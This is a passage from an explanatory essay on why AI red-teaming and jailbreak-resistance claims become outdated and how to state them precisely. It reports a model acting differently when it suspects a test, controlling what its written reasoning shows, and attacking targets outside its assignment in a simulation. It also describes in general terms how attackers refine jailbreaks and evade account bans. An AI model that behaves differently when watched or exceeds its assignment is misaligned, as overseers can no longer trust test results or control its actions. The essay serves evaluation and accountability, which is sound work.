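The most obvious reason is a change to the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a post-launch change that makes the classifier block far fewer harmless biology requests. The looser classifier may also let through attacks that the launch version stopped, so the earlier tests don't show how safe the new version is. Even a change that strengthens safeguards needs a new test, as with GPT-5.5, whose final configuration UK AISI couldn't verify.

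New features have the same effect. At the end of September, OpenAI added an appendix about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, to the Astra system card. An agent that works continuously gives attackers opportunities that a chatbot doesn't, so a jailbreak result for the chatbot doesn't automatically apply to the agent.

A claim can also become outdated when the product hasn't changed. CNAS reports that by January 2026 one of Anthropic's defences had withstood 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. In February, UK AISI described a new automated method that refines an attack using only the model's responses. This had been difficult because a refusal doesn't reveal how close an attempt came to working. The January result still accurately described attacks without this method, but it was now much weaker evidence about what a well-equipped attacker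 could do.

Models that recognise tests create a different problem, because their test results may never have applied to ordinary use. When OpenAI replayed real programming tasks with Astra, the model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's responses at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

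A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, or it may do something harmful because it thinks no real person will suffer. In a simulation, UK AISI saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment, but could not tell how much the model's suspicion that the targets weren't real had influenced its behavior.

Developers can check whether the result changes when they exclude cases where the model mentioned a test. When OpenAI did this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Astra was much better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. These results concern the model's own conduct, but they matter for jailbreak tests too. A model might refuse an attack it recognises from a benchmark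 but comply with an unfamiliar one.

### Security theatre or useful delay?

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people more than it protects them. They also drew up questions to improve red-teaming, including what level of risk is acceptable, whether testers have the resources of a real attacker, and who is responsible for fixing what they find. Only three of the six exercises they examined had led to published, specific examples of harmful behaviour.

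Developers have since become more open, and their stated aims are more modest. OpenAI wants universal jailbreaks to take "considerable time and effort" to find. For biology, it relies on refusals, blocked answers and account bans to create "meaningful friction". Anthropic says its classifiers make jailbreaks very hard to produce, with further layers of defence behind them.

It is reasonable to defend safeguards that people can break on the grounds that account bans make jailbreaks harder to develop. If a jailbreak takes 200 suspicious attempts to develop, and the company usually bans an account after 20, the attacker needs many accounts and a way to avoid having them linked. Red-teamers who don't have to worry about bans may find the same jailbreak in an afternoon.

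But "considerable time and effort" could mean a day or a year, and the aim is too vague for any test to show that it was missed. A developer who wants credit for slowing attackers should publish how long testers took, what it cost them, and what share of their attempts the monitoring system detected. Without these figures, the critics' complaint still applies.

### What laws and safety cases require

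The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice must also explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. But neither the Act nor the code sets a minimum number of tests or a required level of coverage, and the full reports don't have to be public.

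The United States has no equivalent federal law. In June, Anthropic offered designated government partners early access to its models and safeguards for testing, and promised to work towards a voluntary standard for the industry. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to state how much outside evaluators were involved. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a vague but sincere claim of extensive testing would probably not violate it.

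A safety case requires more because it is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed public example for a hypothetical developer. In it, red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would discourage and how much harm would remain. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate and responds if attacks become easier.

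The next step of the calculation in this kind of argument requires an estimate of effort, so "we found no universal jailbreak" isn't enough. The result also depends on assumptions about how many attackers there are and how soon they give up, which are much harder to test than the safeguards.

Outsiders often can't check the whole argument. OpenAI's system card contains only a summary of an internal report on Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI withheld some details because they might help attackers. That risk is a good reason to withhold jailbreaks that work, but publishing the number of testers, the dates and the definition of failure would usually help attackers very little.

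### A vague claim made precise

The library originally announced, "We carried out comprehensive red-teaming of our chatbot before launch." Here is a version a reader could check. All the numbers and dates are invented.

> From March 3 to March 14, 60 outside testers, working separately for ten hours each, tried to make version 2.1 of our chatbot reveal borrowing records. They typed questions in English and Welsh, with all safeguards on, and could see when a safeguard had blocked an answer. We did not ban anyone for repeated attempts. We counted any answer that linked a real borrower to a book as a failure, and two librarians checked every answer our scoring program flagged. No tester succeeded. The 95% upper bound on the share of similar testers who would succeed in ten hours is about 5%. In an earlier trial, 14 of 20 comparable testers found a weakness we had planted in a copy of the chatbot.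 We did not test other languages or instructions hidden in web reviews. This result applies only to version 2.1, and we will repeat the test by September 14, or sooner if we change the safeguards, add a feature or learn of a new kind of attack.

This is too long for a poster at the front desk. A shorter version could read: "In March, 60 testers spent ten hours each trying to get borrowing records from our chatbot in English or Welsh. None succeeded, but we haven't tested instructions hidden in web reviews."
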